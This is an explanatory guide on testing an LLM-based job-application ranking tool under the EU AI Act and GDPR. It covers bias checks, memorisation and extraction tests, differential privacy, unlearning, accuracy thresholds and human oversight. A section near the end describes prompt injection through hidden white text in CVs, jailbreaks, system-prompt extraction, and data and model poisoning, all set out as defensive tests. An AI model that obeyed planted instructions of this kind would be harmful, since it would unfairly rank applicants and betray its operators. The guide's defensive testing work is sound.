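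A gap that chance cannot explain may still have a cause other than discrimination by the tool. More people in group B may have applied for the most competitive vacancies, so the analyst should compare applicants for the same job. Fewer applicants in group B may have had a required licence, which could explain the gap, but the employer would then have to ask whether the job needs the licence. If the gap remains among similarly qualified applicants for the same vacancies, the team should look for its cause in the prompt, the training labels and the text of the CVs.

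The AI Act does not set a maximum gap, so the software company must choose its own acceptance criterion. It might investigate whenever the interval excludes zero, and pass the tool only if the interval includes zero and stays within 5 points of it. Any other result would count as inconclusive, so a team could not pass the tool just by testing too few people. The first example would trigger an investigation, and the second would be inconclusive.

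Wang and Groth's participants said that fixes for unfairness rarely had clear acceptance criteria and that teams often tested with improvised scripts. One said that, with the business wanting the model live, the result was "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". The company can avoid part of that negotiation by approving the 5-point limit before the test, as with its rule for residual risk, and by naming who may delay a release.

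## Personal data inside a trained model

Suppose the software company fine-tunes a language model on past applications, meaning that it continues training an existing model on new examples. It trains on 11,000 of its 12,000 applications and holds back 1,000, chosen at random, for testing. (The figures for the ranking tool are again illustrative.) After training and testing the model, it deletes every CV. Applicants' personal data may still be in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

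### When parameters count as personal data

Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, even though no single parameter stores personal data such as a line from a CV. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can therefore remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

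The EDPB's test covers both extracting personal data directly from the model file and obtaining it by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident. The model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each is "insignificant" for every person in the training data, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can reach may need less testing than one anybody can download. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never pass the test.

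The result changes what the engineer has to build:

| | Anonymous model | Model containing personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and running the model | GDPR does not apply | Needs a legal basis, security and a retention period |
| Giving a copy to another company | GDPR does not apply | Discloses personal data |
| Erasure requests from people in the training data | Concern any source data the company still holds | Concern the model too |
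| New CVs that employers submit | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |

Training on personal data needs a legal basis whether or not the resulting model is anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous also has to be able to prove it. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB expects the documentation to describe the attacks the company considered and to include test reports that state who tested the model, when and how. Until the company has this documentation, it is safer to treat the model as personal data.

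### Data that only some parties can link to a person

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to the comment's author.

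The court held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, but might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking other information. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who could identify the commenters, they would be personal data for that transfer and for the recipient. The SRB had to tell the commenters about Deloitte in either case, because the duty to inform depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the court interprets their definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

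This is of limited help to the software company. If employers replace applicants' names with codes before releasing applications for training, the company could still match them to the original applications, which it hosts for the same employers. Even a company without the originals could identify many applicants from their career histories, since few people have been head nurse at one particular hospital and then moved to another.

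The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling and update guidance from 2014. They are a draft, on which the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October, and no final version appeared to be available by early December. The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details about one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
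- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person in the original dataset.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

Because a model does not usually contain separate records, No Inference will often be the deciding criterion. A model can learn general patterns without breaching it. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from past loans which customers tend to default, then applies the pattern to a new customer. The prediction is personal data about the new customer but reveals nothing about any past borrower. Likewise, the ranking tool can learn that hospitals value intensive-care experience without breaching the criterion. It breaches the criterion if it can complete a sentence about one past applicant's illness and could not do so without training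 on that applicant's CV.

The company might try to solve the problem with a contract clause that forbids employers from extracting training data. Under the draft, such a clause can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also cautions against relying on an employer's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change. It expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so an assessment from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

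### Testing what the model remembers

*Memorisation* means that a model assigns an unusually high probability to a specific passage because that passage was in its training data. *Extraction* means getting the model to produce the passage. *Membership inference* means working out whether someone's data was in the training set, which can be harmful even if the content stays hidden. For example, if a model was trained on job applications, an applicant's current employer could learn that the applicant had been looking for another job.

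*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual extraction test. The tester gives the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The share rises with model size and with repetition in the training data, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Removing duplicates is therefore a simple and useful precaution, especially as applicants often send the same cover letter to several employers.

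Output that matches training data does not prove memorisation, because a capable model can also guess predictable text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. Given the preceding text, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of cases. For comparable passages that were not in the training data, the rate was about 1.8%. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

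Elaborate prompts can also mislead testers about what a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same technique made it produce a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

Their remedy is to compare each training passage with similar passages that the model has never seen. The tester gives every passage a score, such as the probability that the model would generate it, and calculates:

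p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of unseen passages and k is how many of them score at least as high as the training passage. The software company can use its 1,000 held-back applications as the unseen passages. If four of them score at least as high as a particular training application, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. That is low enough to call the application memorised at a false-positive rate of 1%. But at that rate, testing all 11,000 applications would produce about 110 false alarms if the model had memorised nothing. The team should therefore look at how far the number of flagged applications exceeds 110.

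This method can detect memorisation that no user would ever see. For Llama 3.1 70B and passages from books, Cooper and colleagues calculated thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability just above such a threshold is strong evidence of memorisation, but nobody could query the model often enough to make the passage appear. Someone with the model file could instead examine the probabilities directly. For example, they could insert "chemotherapy", "childcare" and "prison" in turn into a sentence about an applicant's career break and compare the probabilities. This is a form of *attribute inference*, which the EDPB lists among the attacks to test for.

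The ranking tool shows recruiters scores, not text, which makes extraction through the product much harder. The team still has to test the model file, because the EDPB's criteria include direct access to the model. It should also check whether the tool scores the applications it was trained on differently from those held back from training, since a consistent difference would allow membership inference from scores alone.

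### What a negative result proves

If the team runs the 50-token test on 1,000 of the 11,000 training applications and finds no matches, the true match rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 33 applications (3 divided by 1,000, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). The company has all the applications, so it can avoid this uncertainty by testing every one.

Even then, the result applies only to that prompt and those settings. A different prompt might recover a passage that the first one missed. Cooper and colleagues warn that when a passage doesn't reach the threshold, this is not evidence against memorisation. The EDPB similarly treats a passed anonymity test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered.

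A positive result is more conclusive. If the team can recover one applicant's phone number, the model is not anonymous, however well it protects the other 10,999 people.

### Differential privacy

Another approach is to limit, through the training method itself, how much any one person's data can affect the model. *Differential privacy* expresses that limit as an inequality:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

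- **M** is the training procedure, which includes deliberate randomness.
- **D** and **D′** are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, which is in one and missing from the other.
- **S** is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would complete a certain sentence with "chemotherapy".
- **P** is the probability of getting a result in S, given the randomness in training.
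- **ε** (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 they must be equal, so the person's data has no effect.
- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance, which lets the result exceed the e^ε limit slightly.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S.

If δ is 0, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can reach odds of at most 2.718 to 1, or about 73% confidence (2.718/3.718).

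| ε | Most the odds can multiply | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may fall far short of them. But the guarantee rules out very little at ε = 8, so a company that chooses such a value relies mainly on its attack tests.

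A guarantee can be weaker than it looks for two reasons. Engineers often apply it to each document instead of each person. If someone sent five applications, ε = 1 per application becomes ε = 5 for that person, and the attacker's highest confidence rises from 73% to 99.3%. The chosen δ may also be too large. A procedure that published one randomly chosen CV out of 11,000 could satisfy the definition with δ = 1/11,000, so δ needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

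In practice, the training software limits each example's influence at every step and adds random noise. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss is often largest for small groups. The company would therefore need to repeat its bias checks and its tests on German applications, of which it has only 600.

No EU text sets a value of ε, although the EDPB names differential privacy as a technique for authorities to look for. The EDPB's draft guidelines suggest a related comparison between data produced with a person's records and data produced without them. Because "insignificant" has no precise definition, the company should record its ε and δ, whether they apply per person or per application, and why it considers the remaining risk insignificant.

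### Requests for erasure and correction

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased on several grounds, for example if a company processed it unlawfully. They can also object to training based on legitimate interest, and the company must then erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. The company normally has one month to respond to a request.

An applicant may have to deal with two controllers, the employer and the software company. The employer can refuse to delete an application it needs to defend itself against a discrimination claim, but that reason does not cover the software company's training copy.

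The company has four technical options, which it can combine:

| Measure | What it changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete source records | CVs, extracted text, labels and training tables | Everything the model learned |
| Filter outputs | What users see | Everything the model learned, plus the filter's own list of names |
| Retrain without the person's data | The whole fine-tuned model | Old copies, and anything in the original language model |
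| Approximate unlearning | Some parameters | An unknown amount of information |

Retraining gives the clearest result because the new fine-tuning never uses the person's data. Training a large language model from scratch again is extremely expensive, but fine-tuning one on 11,000 applications might take hours. The company has to start from the original language model, because further training of the fine-tuned version would keep what that version had learned. The company must also find every application from the same person, including those sent to other employers.

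If the tool has recorded the wrong degree for an applicant, the most important remedy is to correct the record and recalculate the score before the recruiter decides. The company also corrects the training table so that the next version learns from the right degree. If a model generates a false statement about someone, however, there is no field to edit. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct it.

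### Whether unlearning removes information

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. But the model can stop outputting information that its parameters still contain.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the rest. The remaining facts could not be guessed from those used for retraining, so correct answers had to come from information still in the model. For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning.

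*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that unlearned knowledge can be recovered without retraining, by storing the model's parameters with less numerical precision, as engineers routinely do to save memory. Unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision, and 83% at 4-bit precision.

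Both results suggest that unlearning methods, at least those available in 2024, hide information more than they remove it. The results may not fully apply to the ranking tool, because Deeb and Roger found signs that information from a later fine-tuning stage is easier to remove, and the applications entered the model at that stage. But full retraining is also affordable at that stage, so the company has little reason to rely on unlearning, which is the weaker method. If it does use unlearning, it should repeat its extraction tests after further training and at every numerical precision it ships.

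The EDPB lists post-training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the safeguards that can help a company in the balancing test for legitimate interest, but it does not endorse any particular unlearning method. It also suggests letting people report passages a model has memorised and explain how to reproduce them. Such a report would give the company's testers a specific case to check.

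### The dispute over output filters

Whether a filter can satisfy an erasure request depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs, so blocking an output could be enough.

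noyb takes the opposite position. In a 2025 complaint about ChatGPT, it argued that a company cannot simply hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. Squire Patton Boggs made a similar point in its criticism of the draft scraping guidelines.

The EDPB adopted its opinion after the Hamburg paper, and its case-by-case approach is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models store no personal data. The EDPB accepts output filters as a possible safeguard but notes that such measures may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. It does not decide whether a filter alone can satisfy an erasure request. If the model does contain the person's data, noyb has the stronger argument, because Article 17 requires erasure and a filter leaves the data in the model.

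Filters can also fail. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites work in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of commercial language models and extracted training data on a large scale. A filter is still a useful immediate measure while the company prepares a new model. It would do little for the ranking tool, because recruiters see only scores.

### A deletion request to the ranking tool

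Suppose an applicant objects to the use of her data for training and asks the software company to erase it. The company finds no overriding reason to refuse. It removes her application from the training store that week and adds a coded identifier to an exclusion list, so that a later export from the employer's files cannot reintroduce her data. The list is also personal data, and it should contain no more than the training job needs to identify her records.

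The company retrains the model once a month, and each run covers all the erasure requests received since the last one. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation, so the company records why a month is reasonable and what would justify an earlier run, such as the model being able to reproduce a CV word for word.

To meet the acceptance criterion, the list of files used to train the new version must contain nothing from the applicant, and no earlier version trained on her data may remain in production, on test servers or in backups. The team can also check that the new model no longer gives her CV an unusually high probability. This check supports the file list but can't replace it, because a negative membership test is only weak evidence that her data was not used.

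The company could skip retraining if it showed that the model was anonymous. That would probably take more work than a monthly training run, because the model was trained on 11,000 detailed CVs and several engineers can open the model file.

Being able to retrain also helps if the company had no valid legal basis. A data protection authority can then order the company to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB says authorities may consider whether retraining would remedy the breach. If the company has kept its training scripts, the exact version of the original language model and a record of where each application came from, it can offer to retrain the model. Without these, it may have to withdraw the ranking tool until it can build a new model.

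## Accuracy, robustness and security testing

The software company retrains its model every month and has to decide whether each new version is good enough to release. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves the company to decide what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is "appropriate", and Article 9 requires it to set the thresholds before testing.

### What the two articles require

The Commission's request for technical standards defines accuracy broadly, as how well a system performs the task it was designed for (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). This covers more than the statistic of the same name, which is the share of all predictions that are correct.

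Robustness and cybersecurity are hard to separate because sources define robustness differently. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, while paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, therefore treat robustness as resistance to accidents and cybersecurity as resistance to attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), like many engineers, uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate manipulation. Labelling each test with its paragraph number avoids this confusion.

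Paragraph 4 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Suppose the language model stops responding after reading only half the applications for a vacancy. If the ranking tool scored the unread applications zero, they would drop to the bottom of the list unnoticed. A safer design hides all the scores and lists the applications in order of arrival. The team can test this by deliberately cutting the connection to the model. This technique is called chaos engineering, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists it among the methods for checking Article 15.

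The same paragraph requires providers to reduce *feedback loops* in systems that keep learning after release. A feedback loop arises when a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, recruiters mostly invite people from the shortlist, so training the next version on those invitations reinforces the tool's earlier rankings. It is debatable whether a tool that changes only through monthly releases "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, but the same loop arises. The ten random applications that recruiters read without scores for each vacancy partly remedy this, because the ranking did not influence those judgements.

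Performance must also stay consistent throughout the system's lifecycle, though Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define "lifecycle". *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) shows why one test before release is not enough. It examines a financial advice chatbot that looked up answers in a document collection. The operator rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks, and the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed.

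Article 9, as the European Commission reproduces it, also requires tests that help the provider choose risk-management measures and show that the system performs consistently and meets the high-risk requirements. The provider can test at any time during development but must do some testing before release. Testing may include trials in real-world conditions under Article 60. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act does not define "probabilistic", but a sensible reading is that the pass mark must allow for chance.

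The company can commit the metric, threshold and test plan to version control before anyone sees a result, to prove that it set the pass mark first. It also needs fresh test cases from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a tool to pass the same test eventually fit it to that test.

### Accuracy and security under the GDPR

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, accuracy means that personal data are correct and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay.

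If the tool records that a nurse has no degree, although her CV lists one, that is inaccurate personal data, however few errors the tool makes overall. If it records everything correctly but ranks her 300th for a job whose requirements she fully meets, her record is accurate but the system has performed badly, which is a matter for Article 15 of the AI Act. A team therefore needs one test that compares extracted facts with the CVs and another that checks the ranking.

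The score is harder to classify because it is personal data but also an estimate, not a fact about the nurse. Storing it with its date, the tool's version and a label marking it as an estimate makes it less likely that someone will later read it as a fact.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the employer, as controller, and the software company, as processor, to protect personal data against loss, alteration and unauthorised access. They must choose measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The article's examples include encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures.

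If a thief copies an unencrypted backup, this raises an issue under Article 32 of the GDPR, even though the tool still ranks applicants correctly. An applicant who manipulates the tool into ranking them first causes no data leak, but the attack falls under Article 15 of the AI Act. Many controls, such as access rights and logging, serve both articles, but a penetration test that covers only data theft would miss this kind of manipulation.

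The AI Omnibus added a paragraph under which a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The new paragraph does not cover accuracy or robustness. A tool that employers use only through a browser may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the company should check whether that law applies before relying on the paragraph.

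### Filling in "appropriate"

A recent toolkit for almost the same kind of product shows how much the law leaves open. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for recruitment tools built on another company's model. Its accuracy questions cover what the threshold is and how the provider identified it, but the toolkit includes no suggested number.

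Developers should choose a metric based on the harm that errors could cause. If 10 of 400 applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is right 97.5% of the time but misses every qualified applicant. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with skin cancer apps, since most moles are harmless. Two other metrics measure the possible errors separately. *Recall* is the share of qualified applicants that the tool selects, and *precision* is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

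Recall matters more than precision for the shortlisting tool, because a qualified applicant whom it misses loses a chance at a job, while reviewing an unqualified one takes the recruiter a few minutes. In other systems, precision matters more. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that selects videos for children, where leaving out some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through.

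A single score that combines recall and precision would hide which error the tool makes, so the company reports them separately.

The shortlist's length also limits recall. With 20 places and 40 qualified applicants, even a perfect ranking can include only half of them. The company therefore applies the requirement only to vacancies with no more than 20 qualified applicants and states this limit in the instructions for use, where Article 15 requires it to declare its accuracy metrics and levels.

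The threshold can come from a baseline. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that comparing a system with people raises further questions, such as whether to use the average person or the best one. The answer also depends on whether the system replaces a person's work or supplements it. Paul and Nandy propose a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept. The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. The software company has no suitable benchmark for shortlisting, so it runs a trial in which experienced recruiters work without the tool. They find 88% of the qualified applicants, and the company uses that as the floor. The company claims 92% in its documentation and tolerates a drop of 2 points. The threshold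 is the larger of the floor (88%) and the baseline minus the tolerance (90%), so it is 90%. The figures for the ranking tool are illustrative.

One weakness of the formula is that a provider can lower its threshold by claiming less. Only the floor prevents this, so its source deserves the closest review.

The intended purpose determines the test population. The tool is for applications in English and German, so the test needs applications in both languages, in realistic proportions and from the kinds of vacancies that customers post. Two recruiters who cannot see the scores decide who counts as qualified by comparing each application with the written requirements of the job, because past invitations are as poor a guide here as they were for training labels.

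### The acceptance test

The declared requirement is that the tool shortlists at least 90% of qualified applicants. The company picks one qualified applicant at random from each of 400 vacancies and counts how many the tool shortlists.

It finds 372, or 93%. But another 400 applicants would have given a slightly different result, so the company needs a margin for uncertainty. It uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion:

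L = [p + z²/(2n) − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / [1 + z²/n]

Here p is the share found, n is the number of applicants tested and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.93 and n = 400:

L = [0.93 + 0.0048 − 0.0255] / 1.0096 ≈ 0.901

The tool passes if L is at least 0.90.

| Found | Share | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 of 400 | 93% | 0.901 | Pass |
| 371 of 400 | 92.75% | 0.898 | Fail |
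| 93 of 100 | 93% | 0.863 | Fail |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 0.902 | Pass |

The same 93% result passes with 400 applicants but fails with 100, because the smaller test cannot rule out a true share well below 90%.

The company also has to fix z in advance, because choosing it after seeing the result could turn a fail into a pass. Some teams use 1.645, which allows a 5% risk of error at the lower end instead of 2.5%, and 370 of 400 would pass with that value.

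This rule protects applicants better than it protects the company. A tool with a true recall of 90% would pass less than 3% of the time, but one with a true recall of 93% would fail nearly half the time. The company would need about 720 applicants to give the 93% tool an 80% chance of passing. It should set the sample size before the test, since adding applicants after a narrow fail and stopping at the first pass would defeat the purpose of a fixed threshold.

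The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If the company took ten applicants from each of 40 vacancies, one misread job description could make all ten results wrong, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a similar issue about several photographs of the same patient.

A tool can pass overall and still fail for one group. Suppose the tool finds 322 of the 340 applications in English and 50 of the 60 in German. Recall is then about 95% in English but only 83% in German, where the interval runs from 72% to 91%. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, so the company can't report only the overall figure of 93%. It then has to improve the tool's recall in German or drop support for the language, as with the gap in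 its training data.

### What changes with a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same input. Paul and Nandy's chatbot used a *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, of 0.7, at which two identical questions could produce contradictory advice. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but may not remove it. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* links the duty of consistent performance to software containers, which give a program the same environment every time. Containers help with the company's own code, but the language model runs outside the container, on another company's servers.

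The team can run each test application five times and count it as found only if it reaches the shortlist every time. Repeated runs do not enlarge the sample, though. If the team tests 100 applicants four times and the tool finds 93 in each run, the total is 372 of 400, the same figure that passed above, but the test still fails because it covers only 100 people.

Some applicants' scores will be so close that their order changes from run to run. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells recruiters about such cases. The tool could show these applicants as tied.

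A model's output can also change because of wording that should not matter. Tamponi and colleagues separate what must stay stable from the changes it must withstand. For the ranking tool, whether an applicant is shortlisted must stay the same when the CV's form changes but its content doesn't. Changes to text can affect characters, words or whole sentences, so the team makes copies of each test CV with typing errors, synonyms or reordered sections. It does the same with the job description, because two employers may describe the same job differently. The acceptance criterion might be that the shortlisting result stays the same for at least 98% of applicants.

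### Prompt injection and the other named attacks

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in the text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. For example, an applicant could add a line that says the candidate is an excellent match, in white letters on a white background so that the model reads it but the recruiter doesn't see it.

Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection by name, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err. It lists five types of attack or weakness:

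| Named in Article 15(5) | Example for the ranking tool | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone uploads hundreds of fake applications with false labels before retraining | Add marked fakes to a copy of the training data and check whether the filters catch them |
| Model poisoning | A downloaded component contains a hidden trigger | Verify its origin and checksum, then compare its behaviour with the previous version's |
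| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Hidden text raises a score | Score the same CV with and without the text |
| Confidentiality attacks | An applicant gets the tool to reveal its prompt, or training data | Attempt extraction through every output that users can see |
| Model flaws | A very long CV makes the model ignore the job description | Test extreme lengths and unusual formats |

Paul and Nandy's chatbot had never undergone adversarial testing until they ran 200 attacks on it, including prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). The attacks extracted the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) in 23% of attempts and produced prohibited advice in 8%. These figures come from one chatbot and one set of attacks, so they do not predict how the ranking tool would perform.

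For the ranking tool, the team adds a different hidden instruction to each of 200 CVs from unqualified applicants. The test fails if any of these CVs reaches the shortlist because of its instruction. One defence is to compare the text extracted from the file with the text visible on the page and send only the visible text to the model. This does not stop visible instructions, so the test set needs those too.

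A clean result is weaker evidence here than in the recall test. As in the extraction tests, zero successes in 200 attempts puts the true success rate below about 1.5% only for attacks like the ones tested. Attackers look for a method that works and then share it. The team should therefore add new attacks as they become known and repeat the test between releases, especially when the supplier changes the model.

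### Benchmarks built on the AI Act

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them. Researchers have meanwhile built their own. COMPL-AI, by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public tests. Its developers say it is not an official compliance tool.

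Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, used this scheme to test four small open-weight models for a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas. Scores run from 0 to 1, except for the overall score, which is out of 100:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cyber resilience | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
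| Capabilities | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Toxicity (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Overall | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |

The perfect robustness scores do not show that the models are robust. The proper test needs probabilities that the software running the models did not provide, so a simpler test ran instead, and every model got full marks on it. The dashboard discloses the substitution in its detailed view but still includes the result in the overall score. Without it, Mistral's overall score would fall from 67.0 to about 58.7. The privacy score, which also counts towards the overall score, was 0.728 for all four models because that test scanned a set of invented documents, not the models.

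A capability score of 0.800 means that a model passed four of five benchmarks, not that it answered 80% of questions correctly. The models tested are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current leading models.

Even perfect benchmark scores would not show whether the ranking tool finds qualified nurses when working in German. The robustness test uses altered exam questions, and the capability tests include school mathematics and programming. Such benchmarks can help the company choose between language models, but Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose.

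*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well language models judge whether a system complies with the Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, and legal experts marked the violations. A high score would suggest that a model can help review technical documentation.

### Who sets the pass mark

In the example above, the software company chose the metric, the threshold, the test population and the value of z. Critics object that providers therefore in effect judge their own work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the open wording allows misguided choices that cause harm, and Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary choices. Most providers also assess their own conformity, so often no outside body checks the number before the system is sold.

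Technical standards are supposed to narrow providers' choices. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to select and validate metrics and to let providers decide which error rates are acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding field-specific standards to the general ones, with a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. A standard for recruitment could at least define what "finding a qualified applicant" means.

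Supervision is a better answer to the objection. An authority can reject the company's threshold, fine the company or have the tool withdrawn. If the company had chosen 60%, it would have to explain why losing four in ten qualified applicants is appropriate when recruiters without the tool find 88%. But the authority acts after release, and outsiders may lack the access and resources to reconstruct the choices behind a number. Checklists don't help much. The one in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, so a provider could answer yes even if its system had failed them all.

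Because the provider must declare its metrics, customers as well as authorities can see which ones it chose, and Annex IV requires the provider to justify them in its technical documentation. A provider therefore takes a risk if it publishes a number it cannot defend. Numbers from different providers are still not directly comparable, because a rival that declares 95% may have tested on easier vacancies or defined "qualified" differently.

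Critics are right that providers choose the accuracy figure first, and standards seem unlikely to change that soon. Their choice is constrained, though, because they must set the figure in advance, publish it and defend it. An employer comparing two tools would still learn more by running both on the same job applications than by comparing their declared percentages.

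## Human oversight, explanations and notices

A tool that shortlists 93% of qualified applicants misses the other 7%, and the AI Act relies partly on people to catch such errors. Article 14 sets out what the software must let the people overseeing it do, and it applies to the ranking tool from 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part. A tool can pass every test under Article 14 while the employer using it breaches Article 22, because recruiters may not use the oversight functions it gives them.

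### Article 14 as interface requirements

Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each item can become a requirement for the recruiter's screen (the details are illustrative):

| Item | The recruiter must be able to | Design in the ranking tool | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice faults | Unreadable files go into a separate list, without a score | Upload a scanned CV with no readable text |
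| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on output | The recruiter judges some applications before the ranking appears | Plant errors and count how many recruiters find |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Near-equal scores appear as ties, with a note on what the score means | Ask recruiters what a score of 80 means |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | The shortlist controls already specified | The override test |
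| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button for each vacancy | Press it halfway through a scoring run |

Item (a) covers monitoring the tool as well as understanding it. Instructions can state that the tool reads scanned documents poorly, but a recruiter also needs to see that it has just failed to read 30 of them.

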